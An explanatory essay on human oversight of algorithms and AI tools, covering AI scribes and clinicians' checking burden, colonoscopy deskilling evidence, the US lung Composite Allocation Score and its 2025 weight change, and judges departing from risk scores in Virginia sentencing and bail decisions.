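Checking the draft takes some of the time the scribe saves. Physicians in the UCLA trial said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point frequency scale. Most were omissions or wrong pronouns. The researchers recorded one mild safety event.

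Those ratings cover only the errors that physicians noticed. Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing in the draft looks wrong, and the physician has to remember what the patient said. In an Australian pilot reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians accepted 58 per cent of drafts unchanged, although the researchers found some incorrect output. This could mean that most drafts were good or that busy clinicians did not read them closely. To find out, someone would have to compare the signed notes with what was said.

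The same ambiguity affects a study of Providence, a health system based in Washington state. After-hours work did not fall immediately when clinicians began using an AI scribe, but it declined later. The researchers suspect that clinicians initially checked their notes in the evening and spent less time on this as they got used to the tool, according to AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence’s ambient AI*. Clinicians may have learned which errors to look for, but they may also have developed automation bias, and a log of working hours can't distinguish between the two.

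*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies covering 2,885 health professionals. It describes clinicians moving from creating content to supervising what AI creates. AI scribes reduced mental workload, though mostly among volunteers who adopted them early. Tools that interpret scans or recommend decisions had mixed effects and sometimes increased workload. This is likely because a scribe takes over a chore, while a program that flags a possible tumour gives the radiologist a second opinion to consider on top of their own. None of the studies used a validated instrument to measure automation bias or the burden of checking, so it remains largely unknown how much supervising AI biases clinicians' judgement or adds to their work.

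The shift from producing work to evaluating it also happens outside medicine. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) lists it among four reasons why people sometimes lose productivity when they use generative AI. The other three are badly reorganised workflows, frequent interruptions, and automation's tendency to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. If that last tendency holds in clinics, clinicians will save time on simple visits but may need more for complicated ones.

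The same could happen in government offices. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from British civil service job advertisements and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task AI could do. They then had a language model redesign 10,000 of the roles. In its proposals, administration fell from 30.0 to 24.6 per cent of working time, while assurance, which includes reviewing AI output, rose slightly more, from 8.7 to 14.5 per cent. The proposals used the freed time mainly for routine reporting and monitoring.

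No department put these designs into practice, and the researchers had not told the model to favour the work that people do best. The exercise therefore shows what the model produces by default when nobody specifies what the saved time is for. In a separate exercise with 80 teams, the researchers also had the model reduce headcount, and it removed posts from the junior and middle grades.

In the second year after ChatGPT's release, occupations with more automatable tasks had fewer vacancies. At a typical level of hiring, an occupation one standard deviation above the average in automatable tasks had about 10 per cent fewer. Ledingham and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the fall. But if departments are already leaving automatable posts empty, the remaining staff will not get all of the time that AI frees.

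### Whether the skill survives

People who check a machine need much of the skill they have handed over to it, a difficulty Bainbridge described in industrial plants. The best-known medical evidence on whether they keep that skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

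Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations by experienced endoscopists working without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it for routine use. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to Margondai and colleagues. One explanation is that the endoscopists had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention and searched less well when it was off.

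Critics have given several reasons to doubt this. The earlier and later patients differed in characteristics that affect detection. If the later group was at lower risk, for example, there would have been fewer adenomas to find, and the detection rate would have dropped even if the doctors were just as skilled. The study also did not report withdrawal times, which are how long doctors took to withdraw the camera while inspecting the bowel. Rushed examinations in a busier clinic could produce the same decline. The study also included only 19 endoscopists.

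Neither the total number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. Critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. It counts against deskilling, but not decisively, because a small study can easily miss a decline in its secondary measures. Margondai and colleagues also point to an earlier randomised trial, by Ladabaum and colleagues (2023), in which the same class of AI did not improve detection. It seems odd that doctors would come to depend on a tool that did not help them, but people can stop looking carefully because they trust a tool, even when that trust is misplaced.

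The fall in the detection rate is worth investigating, but it does not establish that AI caused a loss of skill. A more convincing study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then have both groups examine similar patients without AI.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that automation left airline pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might differ from a calculator because it also takes over composing ideas, but they regard this as a hypothesis with limited support.

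Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors spot adenomas, which is a skill of perception. They did not test whether doctors had become worse at deciding whether to remove a small adenoma from a frail patient, which involves a value trade-off. The pilots' results are more worrying for judgement, because deciding what to do next is closer to judgement than spotting a growth is. But a pilot dealing with a failed engine usually knows what outcome everyone wants, while a doctor and a frail patient may not.

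Writing notes may help to train this kind of judgement, because the doctor has to decide what mattered in the visit. Resident physicians, who are still in training, saved the most time in Rotenstein's study. The 37 residents who adopted a scribe spent about 94 minutes less on notes per eight scheduled hours, compared with 13 minutes less for fully qualified physicians. The group is small, and Rotenstein and colleagues call for further research because documentation is critical to how residents learn. A resident who has rarely had to condense a rambling conversation into a few lines may be less likely to notice when the scribe has left out the patient's main worry.

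## Lung transplants: people set the weights, software ranks the patients

The American system for allocating donated lungs uses people mainly before individual cases arise, unlike the clinics, where physicians checked each note before it entered the record. A committee decides how much each consideration should count. When a donor's lungs become available, software scores the compatible candidates and ranks them, and nobody weighs one patient's claim against another's at that stage. The formula is public, so anyone can see which value trade-offs it contains, and researchers have estimated how many deaths result from some of them.

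The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the national system under a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). Transplant professionals and patients sit on the OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee, which develops the rules for lungs. The OPTN's Board of Directors has the final vote.

### How the score works

Until March 2023, the software searched for recipients in circles around the donor's hospital, starting with a radius of 250 nautical miles (463 km). Within each circle, it ranked candidates by medical score, highest first. In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) give the example of a candidate at 248 nautical miles who would get an offer before one at 252, even with a lower medical score. The *Composite Allocation Score*, which took effect on 9 March 2023 (Transplant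 Living, *New lung allocation policy in effect*), replaced the circles with a sum in which distance is one consideration among several.

The software rates each candidate from 0 to 1 on each consideration, multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results. With the weights adopted in 2023, which appear in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the maximum is 100 points:

score = 25W + 25P + 15B + 20C + 5D + 10E

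- W is urgency, which is higher for candidates who would probably live fewer days of the next year without a transplant.
- P is expected survival over the five years after a transplant.
- B covers three biological features that make a suitable donor harder to find: blood type, antibodies that rule out many donors, and height. Each carries 5 of the 15 points.
- C is 1 for candidates under 18 and 0 for adults.
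- D is 1 for candidates who once donated an organ themselves and 0 for everyone else.
- E is *placement efficiency*, which is higher when the candidate's hospital is closer to the donor's.

Statistical models predict each patient's urgency and expected survival. The weights in the formula are people's judgements about how much each factor should count against the others. Being a child, for example, counts as much as an extra 0.8 on the urgency rating.

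An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Patient A is very ill and has a poor outlook even with new lungs. Patient B is less urgent but would probably live much longer after a transplant. They are otherwise equal.

| | Urgency rating | Survival rating | Points with weights 25 and 25 | Points with weights 33.33 and 16.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 30 | 35 |
| Patient B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 32.5 | 28.3 |

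B gets the first offer if the two considerations have equal weights, but A moves ahead once urgency has more than about 27.3 of the 50 points they share, as it does when urgency counts double. The weighted sum ranks every pair of patients except exact ties, although the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that there are options no weighting can rank.

People still have some say in individual cases. A Lung Review Board can approve exceptions for candidates whose score does not reflect their condition. Transplant centres can also decline an organ, so the ranking determines the order of offers but not who finally receives the lungs.

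### Where the weights came from

The OPTN used several methods to choose the weights. One, *revealed preference analysis*, infers the weights that would best explain people's choices. If people repeatedly choose a very short candidate over a slightly more urgent one of average height, they are giving the difficulty of finding small lungs at least as much weight as the difference in urgency. Valapour and colleagues report that several rounds of this analysis led to the weights for biology and for patient access (the points for children and past donors). The committee wanted more evidence before dividing the remaining 60 points among urgency, survival and placement efficiency.

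In 2020 the OPTN also asked the transplant community to compare the considerations two at a time, using the *analytic hierarchy process*, a method the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. People find it hard to divide 100 points among many considerations, so participants instead judge which of two matters more, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9.

Suppose a respondent considers urgency twice as important as survival and six times as important as distance, and survival three times as important as distance. These answers are consistent, because two times three is six. The weights are therefore in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, or 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

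Respondents' answers often contradict each other. Suppose someone rates urgency as twice as important as survival, and survival as six times as important as distance. Urgency should then be twelve times as important as distance, but the respondent rates it only six times as important. The method finds a compromise, giving urgency a weight of 56.7 per cent, survival 35.8 per cent and distance 7.5 per cent. It also measures how far the answers contradict each other, so an organiser can ask the respondent to reconsider them.

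The method is good at exposing inconsistencies in one person's views but less good at handling disagreement between people. If half the respondents call urgency three times as important as survival and the other half say the opposite, the usual way of averaging gives both criteria equal weight, which is a view nobody in the group holds. Equal weight may still be a fair compromise, but averaging can't establish that, and a committee that sees only the average may not realise that respondents disagreed.

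A second difficulty is that the effect of a weight depends on its rating scale. In a comment on the 2026 OPTN proposal, the lung physician Thomas Kaleekal explains that the urgency scale concentrates points among the sickest candidates, while the scale for survival after transplant is close to a straight line. Urgency and survival therefore do not influence the ranking equally, even if each has a weight of 25. Someone comparing the words "urgency" and "survival" in a survey would have no reason to know this.

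### The price of a weight

To see what different weights would do, Valapour and colleagues used a computer model that replays the allocation of organs. They took the people on the lung waiting list in 2018 and 2019 and let the model offer lungs under each set of rules, with past data determining how often centres accepted and how long patients lived. They ran each set of rules ten times and averaged the results. Under the old circles, 435 candidates died waiting. The new score reduced this number under every set of weights they tried:

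| Weight on placement efficiency | Deaths if the two survival weights are equal | Deaths if waitlist survival counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

Most of the improvement came from the move to a composite score, since even the worst of the six versions cut deaths by 36 per cent. The number of transplants hardly changed, so the score reduced deaths by prioritising different patients.

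The OPTN adopted the version with equal weights, which led to 260 deaths over two years in the simulation. Counting urgency double would have led to 231, or 29 fewer, but fewer transplants would have gone to the people with the best chance of living long afterwards. This was a trade-off between values, and the committee had the figures. The benefit was harder to see than the extra deaths. Survival two years after transplant was much the same under all the versions, and the data did not allow Valapour and colleagues to follow patients for the full five years that the score is meant to reward.

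In the simulations, the new score also changed who received lungs, which the totals do not show. The share of recipients aged 65 or over fell from 36 per cent to between 30 and 33 per cent, although fewer people of that age died waiting. Transplant rates rose for Latino candidates and fell for White and Black candidates under most versions. The formula contains no term for age above 18 or for ethnicity, so these were side effects of weights that people had chosen for other reasons.

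### Outcomes and incentives

Alvin Roth, an economist who shared a Nobel prize for his work on matching markets, has criticised allocation rules that weight attributes by their importance, arguing that this approach ignores outcomes and incentives. A respondent who ranks urgency above survival doesn't know how many lives that preference will save or how hospitals will respond to the rule.

The first half of the objection can be answered with simulations, which supply the outcomes. The survey helped to narrow the choice, and the committee then compared versions by how many deaths were expected under each. This is a good answer, but it depends on the simulations being right, which can be partly checked against events since 2023.

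The committee found that waitlist mortality for blood types B and O was significantly lower in the two years after September 2023 than in the two years before the new score, according to minutes of its October meeting (OPTN, 2025). ConsultantLive's *Lung transplant waitlist outcomes improved after 2023 allocation system change* reports research by Raddawi and colleagues that found an improvement among the most critically ill. These before-and-after comparisons can't isolate the effect of the score, but they are consistent with the model's forecast of fewer deaths.

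The model was less accurate about who would benefit. It predicted that transplant rates would rise for candidates with blood type O and fall for everyone else. Instead, rates rose for all blood types, but less for type O, so the gap widened. Type O candidates can receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs are also compatible with every other blood type. The OPTN had already changed the blood type rule in September 2023, six months after the score took effect, but the gap persisted. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* similarly finds better access for short candidates and women but continuing disadvantages for type O candidates.

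Simulation answers the second half of Roth's objection less well. The model's acceptance rates came from past behaviour, and people may behave differently under a new rule. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, shows mathematically how incentives can undermine a rule that looks fair. In Okada's model, regions can keep separate waiting lists or share one. Sharing wastes fewer organs, because a surplus in one region can meet a shortage in another. But a rule that treats all patients equally often takes so many organs from high-supply regions that their own patients are worse off than with separate lists. Those regions then have a reason not to join. Okada's solution is to adjust the priorities so that no region loses more than it gains from sharing.

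That result is theoretical and nobody has tested it on the American lung system, but it shows why a survey about patients can't be enough. The respondents in 2020 compared urgency with distance, and had no way to say how a procurement organisation would react to a longer list of distant hospitals.

### Who may change a weight

A dispute over this reaction began in October 2025. The Board was at first concerned that patients with blood type O were at a disadvantage, and the committee was preparing to adjust the blood type points. HRSA also raised the problem that, since the new score took effect, more lungs had gone to patients *out of sequence*, meaning that the organisation placing the organ had skipped people higher on the list. Its representative told the committee that these placements had increased most where lungs now had to travel farther.

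One possible remedy was to give distance more weight, so that nearby patients would rank higher and the list would involve fewer remote hospitals. The committee saw preliminary simulations of this on 30 October (OPTN, 2025). On 13 November it was still discussing alternatives, including measures to speed up placement that the Board had approved but that had not yet taken effect. The Board had asked for a proposal in time for its 20 November meeting (OPTN, 2025).

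The committee voted on 17 November. The most promising option in its simulations raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent and cut the points for hospitals between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles away. In the simulations, this shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the number of centres among the first 25 places on the list from 16 to 14. Waitlist mortality rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

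The OPTN (2025) minutes show disagreement about what these figures justified. HRSA's representative argued that allocation should be orderly and not arbitrary, that the OPTN now faced legal liability, and that the score had been designed for such adjustments. Members replied that out-of-sequence placement had fallen in the previous two months without a rule change. They preferred to watch the data for another three to six months. An analyst from the national transplant registry warned that short candidates already had less access to lungs, which affects women in particular, and that more weight on distance could reduce their access further.

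Twelve members voted for no change, and the minutes record no votes for any of the alternatives. The Vice Chair then asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on acting. Nine chose the 15 per cent version and three abstained.

Three days later the Board adopted that fallback as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2. The OPTN (2025) summary of the meeting mentions the committee's unanimous discomfort and a concern that out-of-sequence placement might rise again once people stopped watching. That concern is a reasonable answer to members who wanted to wait, but the summary does not explain why it outweighed the risk to patients. OPTN documents also differ on who started the process. The 2025 summary refers to the Board's own October directive, while a February summary (OPTN, 2026) describes the change as a response to an HRSA directive.

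The Board took the five points proportionally from every other consideration, so urgency and survival each fell from 25 to about 23.6. If two candidates differ only in urgency and distance, the nearer one might rate 0.5 higher on placement efficiency. That lead used to be worth 5 points and could offset a gap of 0.2 in urgency. It is now worth 7.5 points and can offset a gap of about 0.32. In the 2022 simulations, raising the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent added nine waitlist deaths over two years, although Valapour and colleagues took the points only from urgency and survival and used a different scale for distance.

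### The patients' objections

In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), an American patients' organisation, wrote to HRSA and the OPTN with the support of 17 other groups. It asked when the public could comment, when the new weights would take effect, why the Board had overridden its experts, and what justified the change when out-of-sequence placement of lungs seemed to have largely resolved itself. The foundation later reported that it had received an acknowledgement but no answer, and it resubmitted the letter through a formal complaints channel.

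The new weights took effect in May 2026, before public comment, which ran from OPTN's (2026) announcement that month until 3 July. Nearly 350 people commented through a Lung Transplant Foundation website that supplied a letter for them to complete, so many of the comments are almost identical. They are evidence that the change worried patients, but repeating an argument does not make it stronger. Some people added details of their own, including a man in New Mexico who had waited more than three years and expected the change to move him down the list.

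The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also objected, saying the OPTN had shown neither that lung allocation had a serious problem nor that the remedy would work. The University of Minnesota's lung programme pointed out that patients who are hard to match often need organs from far away.

Kaleekal, whom the minutes list among the committee members present on 17 November, wrote in strong support of the change. He argued that long distances burden small transplant centres, which can't afford the technology for transporting lungs, and that a proportional cut singles out no group of patients. He is right that the other considerations keep their weights relative to one another, so two candidates at the same distance keep their order. But the Minnesota programme worried about candidates at different distances. A short woman with rare antibodies may have no suitable donor within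 400 nautical miles, so a proportional cut would put her at a disadvantage.

The procurement organisation LifeLink of Georgia made a more limited complaint. It accepted that the Board had the authority to decide, but asked it to explain why it had departed from the committee's advice. The committee's members know more than the Board about what happens to lung patients, so their forecast of harm is worth taking seriously. But they can't determine from that expertise how many additional deaths would be too many to accept in exchange for a list that people follow. Somebody with a right to decide for the public has to settle that, and patients can hardly judge whether the decision was a good one without knowing the reasons for it.

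The software currently ranks patients by weights that the committee advised against and the Board adopted as an emergency measure. The measure expires twelve months after it took effect unless the Board adopts it permanently. OPTN (2026) minutes show that in June a Board member asked for figures by organ, which would help to show the new weights' effects, but HRSA's staff were still working on adding them to the public data pages. The Board's agenda for 20 August 2026, published by the OPTN (2026), lists no vote on lungs.

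### When people bypass the ranking

The weights can guide who gets an organ only when people follow the list, and often they do not. In 2024, 22.6 per cent of deceased-donor kidney transplants were made out of sequence. For lungs, HRSA put the share at about 15 per cent. Its representative told the lung committee that the practice had affected about 90 per cent of patients on waiting lists, since diverting one organ can mean skipping many people. A committee member pointed out that nobody knew whether skipped candidates were more likely to die.

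The usual justification for placing lungs out of sequence is that an organ will go to waste if the search takes too long. Lung centres have an hour to reply to the first notice and then half an hour for each of their candidates. A committee member calculated that working through the first twenty names could therefore take at least eleven hours. A donor's family may not want to wait that long. A centre may also accept an organ and then refuse it late, leaving little time to restart the search. One procurement organisation told the committee that it had placed five lungs out of sequence that year, four because the family or the hospital had imposed a time limit and one because of a late refusal.

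These cases are plausible, but they come from one organisation in a part of the country where the practice is less common. Procurement organisations must give a reason each time they skip someone, and these reasons are the best source of evidence on why people override the ranking. When the committee asked for them in aggregate, HRSA's representative replied that the available information was of low quality, so it is hardly usable.

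HRSA blamed the 2023 score, citing the timing and a regional difference. Compliance fell more in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new policy changed allocation most, than in the West, where it changed little. The regional difference is stronger evidence than the timing alone, since a nationwide trend would not produce it. Yet the committee's Vice Chair said that some organisations working under the same rules had reduced the practice by hiring staff and managing their lists better, while others continued to struggle.

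Kaleekal suspected that procurement organisations and certain centres were working together to favour those centres. He thought the evidence fitted this pattern, because lungs were leaving the sequence surprisingly early, around the fifteenth or twentieth place on the list, and the bypassing declined sharply once officials paid attention. The decline suggests that some of the bypassing was avoidable, but it doesn't show favouritism, because a coordinator who had been skipping names to save time would also stop when watched.

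HRSA's representative cited research that out-of-sequence lungs tend to travel farther than others. If coordinators were mainly diverting lungs to convenient hospitals nearby, one would expect shorter trips. The finding fits a last-minute search for any centre that will accept the organ, or centres with good transport technology taking lungs ahead of patients near the donor. Giving nearby patients more points would not obviously solve the problem in either case. The registry's analyst thought it might even make bypassing more common, because short patients and those with type O blood would lose access and their centres would try to compensate.

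By April 2026, before the new weights took effect, out-of-sequence allocation had already fallen since the previous year. The OPTN (2026) summary of that month's Board meeting attributes the fall to closer oversight. It is unclear whether more organs went to waste as a result, because the OPTN had consistently tracked offers only for organs that somebody eventually received. If a coordinator followed the list and the organ spoiled, the statistics on out-of-sequence transplants would still improve. Some committee members believed that some bypassing of the list was necessary to prevent such losses, but the OPTN lacked the data to tell whether they were right.

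Bypassing the list also works against the values in the score. An analyst told the committee that 87 per cent of type O donors' lungs went to type O patients when coordinators followed the list, and 78 per cent when they did not. The coordinators may only have been trying to place organs before the deadline, but their decisions moved lungs away from a group the formula was meant to protect.

For kidneys, the OPTN now plans to replace some of this discretion with rules. Criteria agreed in advance would identify kidneys that are likely to be hard to place, and these would be offered through a separate, faster process. A coordinator would no longer have to decide at night whether to abandon the list. The people who write the criteria would have to decide how much delay is justified, in fairness to the patients at the top of the list, when the kidney may be lost.

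## Virginia sentencing: judges who departed from a risk score

In Virginia's criminal courts, a formula predicts whether an offender will commit another felony, and the judge sees the result before passing sentence. The judge must then decide how much weight to give the prediction against the other purposes of a sentence, such as punishing people in proportion to their blame. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2019), gives the fullest account of what the judges did. A journal later published a revised version under the same title (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024).

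### The score and the cutoff

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, the state set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and a new Sentencing Commission designed a tool to select them. The Commission analysed the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find which characteristics were associated with a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. After a pilot, courts across the state began using the tool on 1 July 2002.

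The tool was a checklist that a prosecutor or probation officer filled in after conviction. It covered people guilty of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and whose sentence under the guidelines would otherwise have meant jail (for up to a year) or prison (for longer). Points depended on the type of offence, any additional offences, gender, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests, earlier felony convictions and earlier incarceration. The Commission chose a cutoff to select the 25 per cent of defendants with the lowest scores. For them, the official ticked the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the cover sheet. This meant probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter term in jail.

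Virginia's judges could overrule the state's risk assessment tool. American states have generally made such tools advisory, according to *Judging Risk*, a study of how Virginia's judges use theirs. Virginia requires judges to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but when the tool recommended diversion, both diversion and the usual jail term complied. A judge could therefore ignore the recommendation and impose the jail term without giving a reason, so the official record doesn't show why judges departed from the score.

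Prosecutors also played a large part in these decisions. Almost nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that both sides had agreed on and the judge only had to approve. Only about 70 per cent of the defendants who seemed eligible received a score, partly because officials were less likely to complete the checklist when there was already a deal. An apparent override by a judge may therefore have been a prosecutor's decision.

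### Youth raises the score and lowers the blame

Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous incarcerations added only 9. Young people are more likely to offend again, so a tool built purely to predict reoffending will count youth heavily against them. Courts, however, have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are more impulsive and less mature, and many of them grow out of crime.

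These two positions are compatible. A 20-year-old who steals a car stereo may be more likely than a 45-year-old to steal again, and also less to blame for the theft. The score measures only the likelihood of reoffending, and someone has to decide how to weigh that against blame.

A judge may not realise that this choice exists. The legal scholars Stevenson and Slobogin, cited in Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), warn that a high-risk label can affect a judge's view of a defendant's character even when the label is based mainly on age. Judges may then unknowingly treat youth as a reason for more blame. In a survey of Virginia judges, only 29 per cent said they were very familiar with the tool, and 22 per cent were unfamiliar or slightly familiar.

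### What the judges did

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges paid attention to the score by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were very similar in age, record and offence, but only those below the cutoff had the tick. In the 2019 version, the defendants with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. In the online appendix to the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023), the difference in sentence length is about 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of just under 11 months.

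The tick therefore had an effect, but judges diverted only 44 per cent of the people recommended for diversion. One judge said of the score, "I also don't go to psychics", and in a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, just half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered it.

A second comparison measured the tool's overall effect. Stevenson and Doleac measured how sentences changed after July 2002 for defendants who were eligible for a score, then subtracted the change for those who were not. This removes the effect of anything that altered sentencing for everyone at the same time. In nearly 65,000 cases, they found no clear change in the share of defendants incarcerated or the length of their sentences. The share with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

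The state had wanted to incarcerate fewer nonviolent offenders. But judges apparently took an unticked box for diversion as advice against it, so while they were more lenient with defendants below the cutoff, they were also harsher with those above it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the diversion rate among eligible defendants went from 34 to 33 per cent.

Even so, replacing low-risk prisoners with high-risk ones should have reduced crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of the first possible explanation, that prison made the high-risk group more likely to reoffend. People just above the cutoff were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years. A second possible explanation is that the tool predicted poorly. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it gave the reoffender the higher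 score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex model with more data reached 59%, so reoffending in this group is hard to predict. The third is that judges had aims besides preventing crime, and the clearest evidence for this is how they treated young defendants.

### Full compliance, in simulation

After the tool arrived, defendants under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older defendants. In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac's simulation put this relative increase at 15 points if judges had always followed the tool.

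The simulated figure depends on how following the tool is defined, because the recommendation left some choices open. Stevenson and Doleac test four alternatives in their published appendix. Judges' discretion protected the young in every version, but by different amounts. The increase for the young is 7.6 points if low-risk defendants facing prison get a year in jail instead and everyone above the cutoff gets the sentence the judge actually gave. It is 15.8 points if all low-risk defendants go free and everyone else gets the average sentence for their score and guidelines.

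Following the tool would also have had a benefit. In three of the four alternatives, the share of eligible defendants behind bars falls by 7 to 19 percentage points. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, quotes the published study's prediction of "a small increase in recidivism". That prediction is tentative because it assumes that prisoners would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If it is right, full compliance would have meant fewer people behind bars and slightly more crime, with young people making up a larger share of those still incarcerated.

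### Telling a value judgement from a mistake

Suppose two judges each give probation to a 20-year-old with a high risk score. The first accepts that he may well offend again but thinks he is too young to deserve prison. The second thinks he is harmless. The court record is the same, although the first judge has made a value judgement and the second has probably made a bad prediction. Researchers can't infer a judge's prediction from the sentence, because the sentence may also reflect retribution or deterrence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging.

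One way to tell the two apart is that learning the true risk would change the second judge's decision but not the first's. The tool's arrival was a crude test of this, since it showed judges which defendants were riskier. If judges had been lenient to the young only because they underestimated the risk, their sentences should have moved most of the way to full compliance. They moved between a quarter and a half of the way, depending on the simulation.

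This suggests much of the leniency was deliberate, but the test has weaknesses. A judge who never looks at the score learns nothing from it, and the score ranked defendants but didn't give anyone's chance of reoffending. Some of the change may also have been a mistake, if judges took a missing tick as a sign of bad character without knowing it reflected age.

Other findings support the same interpretation. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, whether or not the box was ticked. Even judges in the courts that relied most on the score softened its effect on young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac also checked whether judges departed from the score because they could assess risk better. If so, their departures should have matched the predictions of the more complex model, but they did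 not.

Most departures were harsher than the tool advised, since judges declined to divert 56 per cent of the people it recommended for diversion. Some judges may have thought the offence deserved jail. Others may have had no suitable programme nearby; earlier research found more diversion in counties that offered alternatives such as mental health treatment. Judges may also have been protecting their careers, which can suffer if someone they release commits a serious crime, whereas nobody notices if they jail someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge.

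Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders offers some evidence of this fear. The tool could only recommend longer sentences, for those with high scores. But after its introduction, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges a way to defend a lenient sentence if the offender committed another crime, and several judges suggested this to them in interviews. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, similarly found in a study of bail in Kentucky that algorithms can affect decisions by changing the decision-maker's incentives. A judge who chooses a sentence to protect their own reputation may be right about the risk, but is hardly judging what is best for the public.

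### The same pattern, by race

The published appendix compares sentences for people with the same score and the same recommended sentence:

| Defendants | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 24% shorter |
| Women | 11% shorter |
| Unemployed | 9% shorter |
| Married | 6% shorter |
| Black | 15% longer |

Statistically, the harshness to Black defendants is like the leniency to the young, because both are consistent departures from the score for one group. The 2019 version also found that when the box was not ticked, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones. Differences in measured risk do not explain the gap. When Stevenson and Doleac also accounted for which judge heard the case and for a second risk score that included race, Black defendants' sentences were still about an eighth longer.

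So consistency alone can't show that an override expresses a legitimate value. It also matters whether the judge could state the reason openly and whether the law accepts it. A judge can write that a 19-year-old deserves another chance because of their age, a reason legislatures endorsed when they created juvenile courts, but could not write that a defendant deserves longer in prison for being Black. The racial gap may partly reflect case details missing from the data, but a judge would have to name those details to defend it. Requiring written reasons for overrides would help expose the worst of them, though a judge can still find a respectable reason afterwards.

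Discretion can therefore protect one group and harm another. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide. But among the judges who responded most to it, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points and their sentence length by about 17 per cent, both relative to white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing to excuse white defendants' high scores. In Kentucky, Albright found that recommendations of leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some decision-makers followed them more than others.

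### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

The evidence against human overrides is stronger in bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on accuracy and fairness.

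This is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the court assigning cases to judges at random, which meant that strict and lenient judges received similar defendants. The extra people whom a lenient judge released were therefore like those a strict judge would have jailed, and the researchers could observe how they behaved.

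The better judges seem to have noticed useful information that the algorithm lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, presumably because they feared the defendants would flee, but such an address does little to predict misconduct before trial. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people, too few to show what makes a good judge.

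Accuracy in this study means predicting misconduct before trial, and a judge may have other legitimate concerns. Suppose a judge releases a mother so that her children can stay at home, even though her risk is fairly high. If she then misses her court date, the release counts as a bad override. If judges release people for many such reasons unrelated to risk, their overrides will look no better than random, which is what the study found for most judges. The result could therefore reflect mercy as well as carelessness, though the example of the out-of-state address suggests that at least some of the poor performance was due to error.

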